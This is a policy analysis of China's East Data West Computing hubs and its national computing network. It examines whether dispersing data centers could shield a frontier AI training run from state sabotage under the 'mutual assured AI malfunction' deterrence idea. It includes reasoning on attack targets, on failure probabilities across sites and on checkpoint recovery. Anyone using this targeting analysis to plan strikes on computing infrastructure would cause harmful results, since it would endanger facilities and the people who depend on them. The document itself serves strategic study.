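# China's national integrated computing network and East Data West Computing as a dispersed base for training AI

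## The state plan and the strategic question it raises

East Data West Computing is a program that the Chinese government launched in 2022 to send computing work from the eastern provinces to data centers in the west, where power and land are cheaper. It is the geographic core of the national integrated computing network, a wider state project to connect, monitor and allocate computing power across the country. In Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), Gao Wen, director of the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, described the network as a system of high-speed links that joins data centers, supercomputing centers and AI computing centers all over China and lets customers draw on them as needed. He said using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity.

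The national computing network and East Data West Computing have been linked from the start. In May 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and three other ministries issued a plan that covered both the network's hubs and sending eastern data west, according to Huanqiu's *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). By March 2022 the authorities had approved eight hubs and ten clusters, China Daily reported in *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022). A hub is a region that the state has named as a national computing center, such as Guizhou province or the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei area, and a cluster is a planned concentration of data centers within a hub. In December 2023 five agencies issued a single plan to advance the program and speed up construction of the network, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power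 network* (2023). In April 2026 the leadership placed the computing network among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

Roughly, East Data West Computing determines where the large data centers go and which work moves to them, while the network adds links, monitoring and job scheduling. The network also includes some computers outside the eight hubs.

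Gao's comparison with electricity can mislead, because a power grid delivers the power itself, while the computing network only carries data and tasks to places where suitable machines are free, as officials and engineers explained in People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). One of them, the standards official Zhang Xianghong, likened the system to a highway on which remote surgery gets the emergency lane and the training of large AI models can wait in line. A National Data Administration official had made a similar distinction in an interview reposted by the Ewenki Autonomous Banner government, a county-level government in Inner Mongolia, *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024). Self-driving cars and securities trading need computers nearby, but AI training, video rendering and backup can go west because they tolerate delay.

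That sorting concerns the delay between a customer and a data center. A user who submits a training job hardly cares whether the first reply takes five milliseconds or fifty, but the training itself is very sensitive to delay between the accelerators running it.

### How a frontier model is trained, and why in one place

A large AI model consists of numbers called parameters, and it can have a trillion or more of them. Training starts with random values and adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. This work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors. A frontier training run takes months and produces a model at or near the best of its time. It can use a hundred thousand accelerators or more.

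The run proceeds in steps. At each step, software deals out a fresh batch of text or other data among many groups of accelerators, and every group holds a complete copy of the model. Each group computes the model's predictions on its own share, measures the error, and then works backward through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. The resulting list of corrections, one number per parameter, is the gradient. The groups then exchange their gradients, average them and apply the same update to every copy. In its simplest form the update is

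new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where N is the number of groups, g₁ to g_N are their gradients, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After that the next step begins, and a long run repeats the cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

Averaging the gradients ties a training run to one location. In the standard method, no group can start the next step until the slowest gradient has arrived. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full gradient is two terabytes, and traffic on that scale must cross the network at every step. A model of that size also does not fit in the memory of a single accelerator, so each group is a set of chips that divide the model among them and exchange intermediate results many times within each step.

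A message between chips takes microseconds within a building but milliseconds between cities. People's Daily reports that China Mobile's Hubei subsidiary offers a delay of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the national hubs. An accelerator that performs a million billion operations a second could do ten trillion in that time. If it waits instead at every exchange, most of an expensive machine's capacity is wasted. Developers have therefore packed their accelerators as close together as power and cooling allow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the resulting facilities as warehouses of specialized chips "consuming as much power as small cities".

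"One site" can, however, include several buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of these facilities, counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, with 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb. The largest American builders are increasingly focused on training across several buildings and campuses, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Strong engineering constraints favor training at a single site, but engineers are working on each of them.

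The way training software handles failures also matters when considering an attack. With a hundred thousand chips at work, something breaks many times a day, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume: the parameters, the running averages that most training methods keep for each parameter, and the current position in the data. After a failure, technicians replace the broken part, reload the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up about a dozen terabytes. It fits on a handful of disks, so engineers can copy it to another city, which they cannot do with the accelerators that produced it.

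### How China counts computing power

Chinese officials report computing power in FLOPS, floating-point operations (sums and products of decimal numbers) per second. One PFLOPS, which Chinese sources often shorten to "P", is 10¹⁵ operations per second. One EFLOPS is a thousand times as much, or 10¹⁸. The Beijing municipal government's official glossary, *名词解释*, equates one EFLOPS to roughly two million ordinary laptops. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator since 2023, is rated at just under 1 PFLOPS for AI work, so one EFLOPS is on the order of a thousand such chips.

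These ratings depend on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Many accelerators run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a total that omits the precision can be off by that factor. At least one official series states the precision. Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reported that the network's monitoring platform covered 1.45 million PFLOPS (1,450 EFLOPS) at 16 bits in August 2026. That figure is still the rated maximum for the installed chips and does not measure the work they do.

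To relate such totals to training, suppose for illustration that a run needs 10²⁷ operations. On 100 EFLOPS of accelerators, it would take 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, if every chip ran at its full rating. Real runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that rating, so the run would take around 290 days. To finish within a few months, a developer needs several hundred EFLOPS of accelerators working together. A country can own many times that amount and still have no single site capable of the run if its chips are spread across a thousand locations.

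### The threat to sabotage AI projects

The plan concerns military planners because AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that this could happen with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear arsenals would no longer protect them. Rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so powerful states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding. Each state would then hesitate to try, knowing that its own project could also be sabotaged.

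The three called this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The means range from espionage and covert sabotage of training runs to open attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, restates the argument claim by claim to test it. His restatement includes "kinetic strikes on compute and energy infrastructure".

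Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) themselves stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a first strike, whereas MAIM threatens to preemptively disable the project of a developer that races ahead. The attacker need not be identifiable. The threat therefore depends on the attacker's ability to stop the project, and much of the deterrent would be lost if a developer could continue training after an attack.

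Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons for thinking that a state could stop a frontier AI project today. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. The geographic reason is that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. That claim rests on four assumptions: frontier projects are few because of their cost, large because of the power and cooling their chips need, visible because of their size, and fixed in place. An owner under threat cannot move a data center, and Epoch AI considers it extraordinarily fast for the largest sites to go from empty land to operation in under two years.

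Visibility is the least certain of the four for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that tracks construction by combining satellite images with building permits, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tries out the method on sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. But only three of the 86 sites on a map made from Epoch's data are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which presents the map, attributes this to what open sources can verify and warns against reading it as a sign of where the computers are. Intelligence services have better pictures than the public does, but they may not be able to tell what a given building is computing. One criticism of MAIM, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, starts from this difficulty.

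Burying a data center is one way to protect it, but Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that this is impractical at this scale. Another way is to disperse the computing across several sites, and on a map China's program looks ready-made for this. It has eight hubs, spread from the coast to the edge of the Gobi, with fast links between them and a common system for assigning work. If one training run could use several hubs at once, or move between them, a rival would no longer face a project confined to a few fixed sites.

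Chinese officials, however, explain the program in economic terms, and much of what they describe would concentrate computing. The 2023 plan called for the hubs to take more than 60 percent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025. Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center, a government research body, told People's Daily that centralized development is "a defining feature" of the network. Peng's *China is spending billions on a national computing network* reports that Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, has acknowledged that concentrating resources brings security challenges as well as efficiency. The program therefore moves computing away from the eastern cities while gathering it into a limited number of very large parks. Which of these two movements matters more to an attacker depends on the question being asked.

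### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether China's computing power is spread out depends on how much each hub holds, how large the biggest single site is, and which chips that site contains. National totals do not show this. The 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing that Xinhua reported for June 2026 combines machines of many makes and owners, most of which will never work on the same problem. A country could have accelerators in all ten clusters and still have every chip suitable for training a frontier model in one of them.

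Whether a single training run can be split across data centers depends on how quickly the links can carry gradients between them and how much delay the training method can tolerate. Most of what officials mean by scheduling is sending a whole job to one place rather than another, such as Gansu instead of Shanghai, which moves the run without dividing it. Evidence on whether a run can be split has to come from cases where engineers trained one model on accelerators in two or more data centers at once. The relevant details are the size of the model, the distance between the sites, and how much slower the training was than it would have been in one data center.

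Splitting a training run across several sites can make it easier to disrupt. With the standard method, every site must deliver its gradient before any site can take the next step, so losing one site halts them all. If a run uses n sites and an attacker has an independent chance p of disabling each, the chance that the run stops is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 percent, a run on one site has a 10 percent chance of stopping, and a run across five sites has about a 41 percent chance.

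A training run that stops can resume after a delay if a recent checkpoint exists elsewhere and the developer has enough spare capacity, meaning computing power beyond what the run needs. How long a delay the project can survive depends on how close its rivals are. But a run confined to a single building could recover the same way, provided its owner kept a copy of the checkpoint in another province and had a second site of similar size to load it on.

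## The hubs: where they are, how large they are and why they were built

Whether China has a second site big enough to continue an interrupted training run depends on where its data centers are and how large each one is. Ministries in Beijing have tried to steer both since 2021 and have mostly pushed builders toward fewer, larger sites.

### From the first plan to the "six networks"

In the hub plan of May 2021, the planning commission and its partner ministries named the eight hub regions and divided the work among them. The regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and the Chengdu-Chongqing area have many users, so they were to add data centers in and around crowded cities without exhausting land, water and power. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have renewable energy and a suitable climate, so they were to take computing work that can tolerate delays from the whole country.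 For the first phase, the ministries limited each hub that crosses provincial borders to two data center clusters and each hub inside a single province to one. Those limits allowed twelve clusters, and the government approved ten.

In July 2021, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set a target of 200 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds by the end of 2023, with more than 70 percent of it in the hubs (China Securities Journal, 2021). Approvals for the hubs came in batches. *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth* (Fan, 2022) reported four approvals on February 16, 2022. The planning commission announced the ten clusters a day later, which completed the layout, according to Global Times' *China approves 10 national-data center clusters for greater computing power* (2022).

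Builders seem to have followed the layout only in part. In October 2023 the government issued MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set targets up to 2025. The five-agency plan followed in December and reserved 60 percent of new capacity for the hubs. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American business-intelligence firm Strider and the Washington nonprofit SCSP, notes that the agencies now demanded "rigid implementation" and encouraged companies to move model training west. According to the report, the sharper tone suggests that earlier construction had strayed from the plan.

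In July 2024 the commission and its partners issued an action plan for low-carbon data centers. Under the plan, new large data centers should go first to the clusters inside the hubs, and local governments should merge small, inefficient ones. A city whose data centers are less than half full after a year of operation should, in principle, plan no more large ones.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues East Data West Computing and adds a tiered system of large and small computing sites, according to Wang and Wu's *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (2026). On April 28, 2026, the Politburo put computing among the six networks, which China Daily's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2026) lists among measures to raise domestic demand. In September MIIT added a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by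 the end of the decade, as part of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of spending on information infrastructure, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

### The eight hubs and ten clusters

The distances below are rough straight lines from each cluster to the nearest seacoast, and 1,000 P make one EFLOPS.

| Hub | Cluster | Province or city | From the coast | Reported or planned scale |
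|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Hebei | 300 km | — |
| Yangtze River Delta | Delta demonstration zone | Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | 50 km | — |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Anhui | 250 km | — |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Guangdong | 200 km | 500,000 racks planned by 2025 |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Sichuan | 1,100 km | — |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Chongqing | 900 km | 30,000 P of AI computing in 2025; 100,000 P planned for 2027 |
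| Guizhou | Gui'an | Guizhou | 550 km | — |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 500 km | About 120,000 P of AI computing in Hohhot, mid-2026 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Gansu | 950 km | 800,000 racks planned |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Ningxia | 1,100 km | — |

A site marked with a dash may still have computing equipment. Gui'an, for example, already has a cluster of Huawei Ascend processors, according to *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business news site Huxiu about Chinese AI companies moving their computing home.

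Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has the largest dated figure, and its Horinger district holds the cluster. Lian Peng (廉, 2026), writing in a newspaper of the national statistics system, reports that the city has more than 125,000 P in total, 96 percent of it for AI, and aims to have more than 400,000 P by the end of 2026. Chongqing's figures come from the city government's computing plan (2026). They count "schedulable" AI capacity, which the city's platform can assign to users, so they may include machines in other provinces.

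The figures available here for Shaoguan and Qingyang are planned capacities, counted in racks. Meng (孟) gives the Shaoguan target in *2025年韶关“东数西算”集群 将实现“全绿电”*, and Huanqiu's report on the Qingyang industrial park gives Qingyang's target of 800,000 racks. A standard rack in these plans draws 2.5 kilowatts, so Qingyang's racks would need two gigawatts. The industrial park at the center of the Qingyang cluster covers 17,000 mu, or about 11 square kilometers.

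The hubs are less concentrated in the west than the program's name suggests. Jin (2022), in *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West*, counts five western hubs, including Chengdu-Chongqing. The other three include Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and their clusters all lie within about 300 kilometers of the sea. Data centers on the edge of Shanghai and in Gansu can both satisfy the siting rule.

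### Large sites that the ten clusters leave out

Several of the biggest projects are in places missing from the 2022 list. Ulanqab, a city east of Hohhot, belongs to the Inner Mongolia hub but has no national cluster. According to Huxiu, it plans 800 megawatts of data centers, and its builders need a year to deliver the first 120. Xinjiang, in the far northwest, is not a hub, but Chongqing has a computing base there. The city's government wants companies to add clusters of at least ten thousand AI chips to the base and run them as a cheap "token factory", a plant that sells the output of AI models by volume.

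Zhengzhou, in the central province of Henan, is also outside the hubs. A computing cluster with 60,000 Chinese-made accelerators opened there in April 2026, and a state television report carried by Huanqiu (2026) calls it China's largest for AI in science. The cluster is the core of the national supercomputing internet, a separate network that links more than 30 centers and 200,000 accelerators, close to a third of them in Zhengzhou.

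The national planners have begun to accommodate such places. Xinhua now describes the layout as "8+10+3", where the 3 refers to zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. Companies are also building on a new scale. China Mobile, a state-owned carrier, is setting up parks that draw about a gigawatt each, and its contracts for AI data centers exceed seven gigawatts, China Daily reported. The newspaper did not say how much of that contracted capacity is running.

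### How much computing power the country has

China's AI computing power was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to Huanqiu's report on that year's national computing conference. The National Data Administration put it at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, in an annual report summarized in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Later figures were 1,880 EFLOPS for March 2026, from state television, and 2,185 EFLOPS for June, from MIIT's conference.

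On these figures, the total doubled in the second half of 2025 and then grew by 37 percent in the first half of 2026. Some of the doubling may reflect better counting, because different agencies produced the two numbers and only ten provinces had connected their monitoring platforms to the national one in August 2025. The target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030 implies growth of about 40 percent a year from mid-2026, far below the 177 percent of the past year. At the recent pace, China would pass the target around the end of 2027.

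To compare the June total with other countries' stocks, it helps to express it in Nvidia H100s, each with a rating of 0.99 PFLOPS for 16-bit numbers:

2,185,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.99 PFLOPS ≈ 2.2 million H100s

This conversion holds only if China's official totals also count 16-bit operations. The totals usually appear without a number format, but there is indirect evidence that they do. The network's monitoring platform reports in 16-bit terms, according to Yicai. Wang and Wu write that the platform covered 1,370 EFLOPS in spring 2026, or about 72 percent of the national total. That implies a national total of about 1,900 EFLOPS, which is within 2 percent of the official figure for March, so the two counts almost certainly use the same format.

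Older official figures probably use a different unit from the newer ones. In its 2023 action plan, the government aimed for 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, of which 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS, would be for AI. It then reported fifteen times that amount for AI at the end of 2025, a gap that growth alone is unlikely to explain. Strider and SCSP treat the target as a count of 32-bit operations and double it to compare it with 16-bit figures, but the correction may need to be much larger. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its AI circuits but only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit ones, a ratio of almost fifteen. Much of the increase from the old targets to the new totals could therefore come from the change of unit, so a growth rate calculated across the two series is unreliable.

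There are few independent estimates of the stock. The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur, cited by Strider and SCSP, put China's AI computing at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, measured at 16-bit precision. That is below the official figure of 788 EFLOPS for mid-2025. An official institute had reported only 246 EFLOPS for all types of computing in June 2024, which again suggests that it used a different unit.

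Strider made its own count by searching Chinese sources for data centers that their owners or officials describe as AI or supercomputing centers and that became public before March 2025. It found 207, of which 106 were running and 101 had been announced. Strider could establish the capacity of 94 of the running sites, which totaled just over 350 EFLOPS. The announced sites would add at least 395 EFLOPS.

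So the running sites that Strider could find from public documents in 2025 held less than half of the computing power that China officially reported for about the same time. Strider's method explains a good part of the gap. It searched for facilities with a particular label, which large internet companies need not use for their own data centers. Twelve running sites had no known capacity, and the analysts could not tell which number format most owners used. The official figure could also be inflated, since local governments gain from reporting large numbers. Strider's count does not show how much each of these matters.

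A rough check on electricity does not rule out the official total. An H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 2.2 million of them would need around three gigawatts. Chinese chips generally do less work per watt, so they would need more power for the same computing capacity. But CCPIT reports that China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, enough for about 34 gigawatts of equipment at 2.5 kilowatts per rack.

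The total of "2.2 million H100s" still overstates the computing power China could bring to one training run, because it adds together chips of many makes at their maximum rated performance. But it also leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies could have access to about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. Under a US rule in force since November 19, 2026, a data center needs a license for new advanced chips if it gives a Chinese company more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Companies that lose this foreign capacity will have to train in China, most obviously at the hubs.

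### Scattered halls and very large parks

More than 80 percent of China's AI capacity was in the eight hubs by the end of March 2026, which Wang and Wu present as a trend toward concentration. The figure is nearly useless to an attacker, because that capacity could be in a thousand small sites or ten enormous ones. Inner Mongolia alone is larger than France and Germany together, and the hubs also cover the country's three richest urban regions, where many data centers stood before the program began.

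Computing capacity is still quite scattered across individual facilities. The monitoring platform covered 1,129 of them at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT. If the following spring's 1,370 EFLOPS were divided evenly among them, each would have about 1.2 EFLOPS, the equivalent of 1,200 H100s. Strider and SCSP found at least one AI data center in every province-level region except Tibet, although ten regions held more than half of them.

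Much of this spread came from a building boom that central planners did not want. According to Huxiu, local governments announced more than 500 AI computing centers in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Many stood idle even though AI laboratories were short of chips. The laboratories needed ten thousand or more matching accelerators on one fast network, but the new centers mostly held small batches of older accelerators. A rival would have no reason to attack these centers, and they could do little to help a developer that lost a large site.

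The larger sites matter more. At the end of 2025, China had 42 large AI chip clusters, usually meaning clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators. Zhengzhou's, with 60,000, is one of the largest that officials have publicly described. If each chip has half the rating of an H100, the site has 30 EFLOPS, or 1.4 percent of the national total. The entire city of Hohhot has about 120 EFLOPS, or between 5 and 6 percent. Lian mentions several separate clusters there, including those of Huawei and ByteDance's cloud division.

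These shares look small, and they might suggest that no single strike could do much harm. But they are also small next to the needs of a frontier run. Take the illustrative run of 10²⁷ operations again, at 40 percent of the rated speed. Every AI chip in Hohhot, working on nothing else, would need

10²⁷ ÷ (0.4 × 1.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 240 days. In mid-2026, then, the Chinese city with the largest reported AI capacity could not finish such a run in a few months, even if all its owners cooperated and all its chips could work together. Unless some company has a much larger site that it keeps quiet about, a Chinese run of that size would have to use several cities or rented machines abroad.

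That could change within months. If Hohhot reaches 400,000 P by the end of 2026 and keeps the same share for AI, the run would take about 75 days. The city would then hold perhaps a seventh of the national total, assuming the total keeps growing by about 300 EFLOPS a quarter. The gigawatt parks could be larger still. One gigawatt could power some 700,000 H100s, or roughly 700 EFLOPS, a third of all the AI computing China had in June. Chinese chips would provide less, but still far more than officials have reported for any single site.

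The 2024 siting rule adds to this concentration by closing small halls and sending large projects to the clusters. Over the next few years, a handful of very large parks, hundreds of kilometers apart, will probably each hold a sizable part of the country's best chips. This is convenient for developers, because one park will be enough for a frontier training run, but it also leaves a rival with fewer important sites to focus on.

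### Power, land and regional development

Officials have given much the same reasons for the program since it began. In an interview with Xinhua that the Chinese government's website carried in 2022, the planning commission's Sun Wei said that most data centers were in the east, where shortages of land and energy threatened their growth. The west had plenty of both, especially renewable power. Sun compared the program with the canals that carry southern water north and the lines that carry western electricity east. Moving data is cheaper than moving either, since the losses over a thousand kilometers of optical fiber are worth far less than those over a power line of the same length.

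Electricity prices support this account. An early analysis by the Japanese bank Mizuho (2021) named cheaper power in the west as a reason for processing eastern data there. Xinhua reports that green electricity in Inner Mongolia now costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and that outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year. Twenty of China's thirty leading private computing companies have set up there, with investments of more than 200 billion yuan, and these advantages were probably enough to attract them without a military reason.

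Regional development is the other constant aim. Four of the hubs are in what Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) calls "economically backward regions". To make the arrangement attractive to both sides, the ministries used their 2024 action plan to encourage eastern and western governments to form pairs and set up "computing enclaves", facilities in the west that serve an eastern partner. Local officials have responded enthusiastically. Hohhot, for example, sets aside 128 million yuan a year to subsidize computing and AI, and it planned 90 technology projects worth 200 billion yuan for 2026, according to Lian.

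Economic stimulus and the shortage of advanced chips have since become more important as additional motives. Soon after the April 2026 decision, People's Daily cited an estimate that a trillion yuan of traditional infrastructure adds 0.7 to 0.9 trillion directly to national output, and it expected computing to have a stronger effect. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that US export controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it already has, and that pooling computing power nationally helps it do so.

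### Did planners also think of war?

China has moved strategic industry inland for military reasons before. In 1964, its leaders feared attack by the United States and, increasingly, the Soviet Union, so they began the Third Front, a program to build factories and laboratories in the mountains of the southwest and northwest. The siting rule was "near mountains, dispersed, concealed", and in practice planners often added "into caves". The work lasted more than a decade and involved over four million people at its peak, according to Huxiu's essay on AI.

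Sichuan, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia were all Third Front territory, and all four now have national data center clusters. Some other evidence could point the same way. Semafor's *China pledges self-reliance, energy independence* (2026) connects the decisions of the Politburo's April 2026 meeting with the Iran war. Strider and SCSP found that 88 of the 856 organizations behind China's AI data centers, counting parent companies, had ties to the armed forces, the defense industry or entities under US restrictions. Tencent has a data center in tunnels under a hill in Gui'an, though it opened the site in 2018, before the program existed.

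None of this shows why the state chose the hubs. Military customers can rent computers anywhere, and the self-reliance that Semafor describes mainly concerns energy and supplies. Huxiu's parallel also concerns an industry that foreign restrictions have forced to rely on its own resources. Huxiu's author does not claim that anyone placed the data centers with air raids in mind.

The policy texts give the idea little support. "Safe and reliable" is one of the four principles in the 2021 hub plan, but the ministries explain it as protection for networks, platforms and personal data, and the security tasks they list are ones such as encryption and leak detection. They do ask for trials of how to use data in emergencies, giving public health, natural disasters and market regulation as examples. In the security section of their 2026 plan, Chongqing's officials call for safety drills and Chinese-made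 chips but don't mention shelters or keeping sites apart.

The government could have a wartime purpose that it keeps secret, but its published rules work against one. Local governments advertise, rather than conceal, where their data centers are and how much computing power they hold. The ministries want small, scattered sites merged into large ones. The rule on half-empty data centers is the strongest evidence, because someone planning for the loss of a site would want idle machines elsewhere. The ministries treat idle machines as waste and tell cities that have too many to stop building.

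## How the network joins the sites: job scheduling and optical links

A national computing network that can find free accelerators for a startup in Shenzhen might also find a new site for a frontier training run that has lost its own. That depends on what the scheduling software does, how many machines it controls, and how much data the cables between sites can carry.

### One job, from request to result

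A startup that came out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a large model through a computing platform set up by the city of Shenzhen, using accelerators almost 900 kilometers away in Guizhou. The case comes from *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The report also explains how such a transfer works.

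Before customers can find and use a machine, its owner has to register it. The owner receives an identifier, which CAICT calls a C-URL because it works much like a web address. The identifier lists the machine's type, specifications and location, and the network path to it. The owner also installs a gateway, software that translates outside requests into commands for the owner's system. Monitoring software then reports how busy the machines are.

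When a customer submits a job, the platform looks for computing resources that match it. Shenzhen's software compares computing and network needs, location, hardware, performance and price. On Hubei province's platform, customers can choose to prioritize low cost, an early finish, security, a short network delay or green electricity.

The type of chip considerably limits where a job can run. Xia Lixue, chief executive of the startup Infinigence AI, said in China Securities Journal's *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026) that Chinese centers use more than ten kinds of accelerator with incompatible software. According to CAICT, moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can require rewriting much of its code.

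Once the platform has chosen a site, the task and its data have to get there. The task often travels as a container, a package that holds the program and the software it depends on. Containers are fairly small, but the data may be large. A hundred terabytes of training data would take about nine days to send over a 1 Gbit/s line (a billion bits per second), and just over two hours at 100 Gbit/s.

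Fast lines have become much cheaper. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal that leasing a 100 Gbit/s line between Jinan and Beijing for a year could cost more than a million yuan two years ago but now costs 200,000 to 300,000. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, still counts distance as a cost, because the available machines may be in the north and the data in the south.

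The accelerators then run the job inside their own data center and exchange gradients over its internal network. The finished model or other output goes back to the customer. Platforms can bill by the card-hour (one accelerator working for one hour), which makes offers from different owners easier to compare.

### Who runs the platforms

He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, told China Daily that China's strategy was shifting from building individual computing centers to connecting them (*Connecting nation's computing networks*, 2026). Several organizations are connecting the centers, and their systems overlap.

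The planning commission and the National Data Administration oversee the monitoring platform at the Pengcheng Laboratory. The platform covers all ten clusters and was monitoring 1,370 EFLOPS of computing power in June 2026. Deng Qing of the laboratory told Wang and Wu that monitoring serves as "the eyes of the computing power network" and has to come before scheduling. By late August, more than 20 organizations that schedule computing had joined the platform, Yicai reported, but its official name still described it as a test platform. The laboratory was also developing a command center for very large jobs, according to *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026), a report by Xinwen Lianbo, state television's main news program.

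MIIT has a separate system with one national node, regional nodes and industry nodes. The national node issues the identifiers. The other nodes run their own service platforms but must follow common technical standards and trading rules, according to a 2026 notice from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission. Under the notice, companies and other organizations with registered capital of at least 50 million yuan can apply to build an industry node. It describes the nodes' services as market-based. The ministry has approved 17 regional nodes, its chief engineer Zhong Zhihong said in a state television report carried by National Business Daily (2026).

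The ministry's China Computing Platform monitors computing resources, and by September 2026 it covered all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland. Its marketplace, the "computing supermarket", has more than 200 providers and 2,000 products, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). The newspaper lists integrated scheduling among the platform's next steps.

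The national supercomputing internet, with its core node in Zhengzhou, seems further along with scheduling. In the state television report that Huanqiu carried, He Mujun of the computing company Sugon explained that users describe what they need in ordinary language, and software then breaks the request into tasks and finds machines for them.

Companies run many of the other marketplaces. The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom have schedulers that manage other firms' idle machines alongside their own. CAICT compares such services with Nvidia's Lepton, which matches developers with Nvidia chips at many cloud companies. Fang argues that customers should combine capacity from different sellers themselves, because customers care most about cost. A model developer could rent some accelerators from DataCanvas and others from a competitor, and use both over a fast private network.

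### How busy the machines are

A developer that lost a site would need idle capacity elsewhere in China. MIIT puts the national utilization of computing facilities at 71.4 percent, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). If that rate held for the 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing, about 625 EFLOPS would be free. On paper, that could complete the illustrative run of 10²⁷ operations in less than seven weeks.

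But the figure is a poor guide to spare capacity, because it covers computing facilities in general and Xinhua does not define it. It could refer to racks with equipment in them, machines under contract, or the time chips spend calculating. Xia puts average utilization at AI computing centers below 60 percent. Fang says that most customers other than foundation model developers struggle to use more than 20 percent of their GPU capacity in a single line of business. He compares them to someone who hires a car for a month and drives it for two or three days.

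These numbers can all be right if they measure different things. For example, if customers have rented 71.4 percent of the accelerators and use a fifth of what they rent, only 14 percent of the stock is working at any moment. Xia and Fang both sell services to reduce this waste, so they have a reason to emphasize it, but they also see how customers use the machines.

Utilization also varies by site. An AI center in the mountains at Lichuan, Hubei, has about 150 PFLOPS, equivalent to about 150 H100s, and reports utilization of more than 80 percent. On the supercomputing internet, according to Huanqiu, utilization rose from less than 50 percent to full load after the operators began to queue jobs and balance them between centers. This is good for ordinary users, but it removes the spare capacity that a developer would need in an emergency. On a full network, an interrupted training run can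 resume only if someone displaces other customers.

### Placing a whole job or dividing it

In the Guizhou case, the Shenzhen platform placed a whole training job at a distant site. Engineers describe the network's normal work in the same way. Zhang Huawei, a product manager for China Mobile's scheduling platform, told Wang and Wu that a task's urgency, budget and chip requirements should determine where it runs.

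Splitting one training job between sites would be harder to schedule, because the scheduler would have to reserve suitable chips at each site and network capacity between them, perhaps for months.

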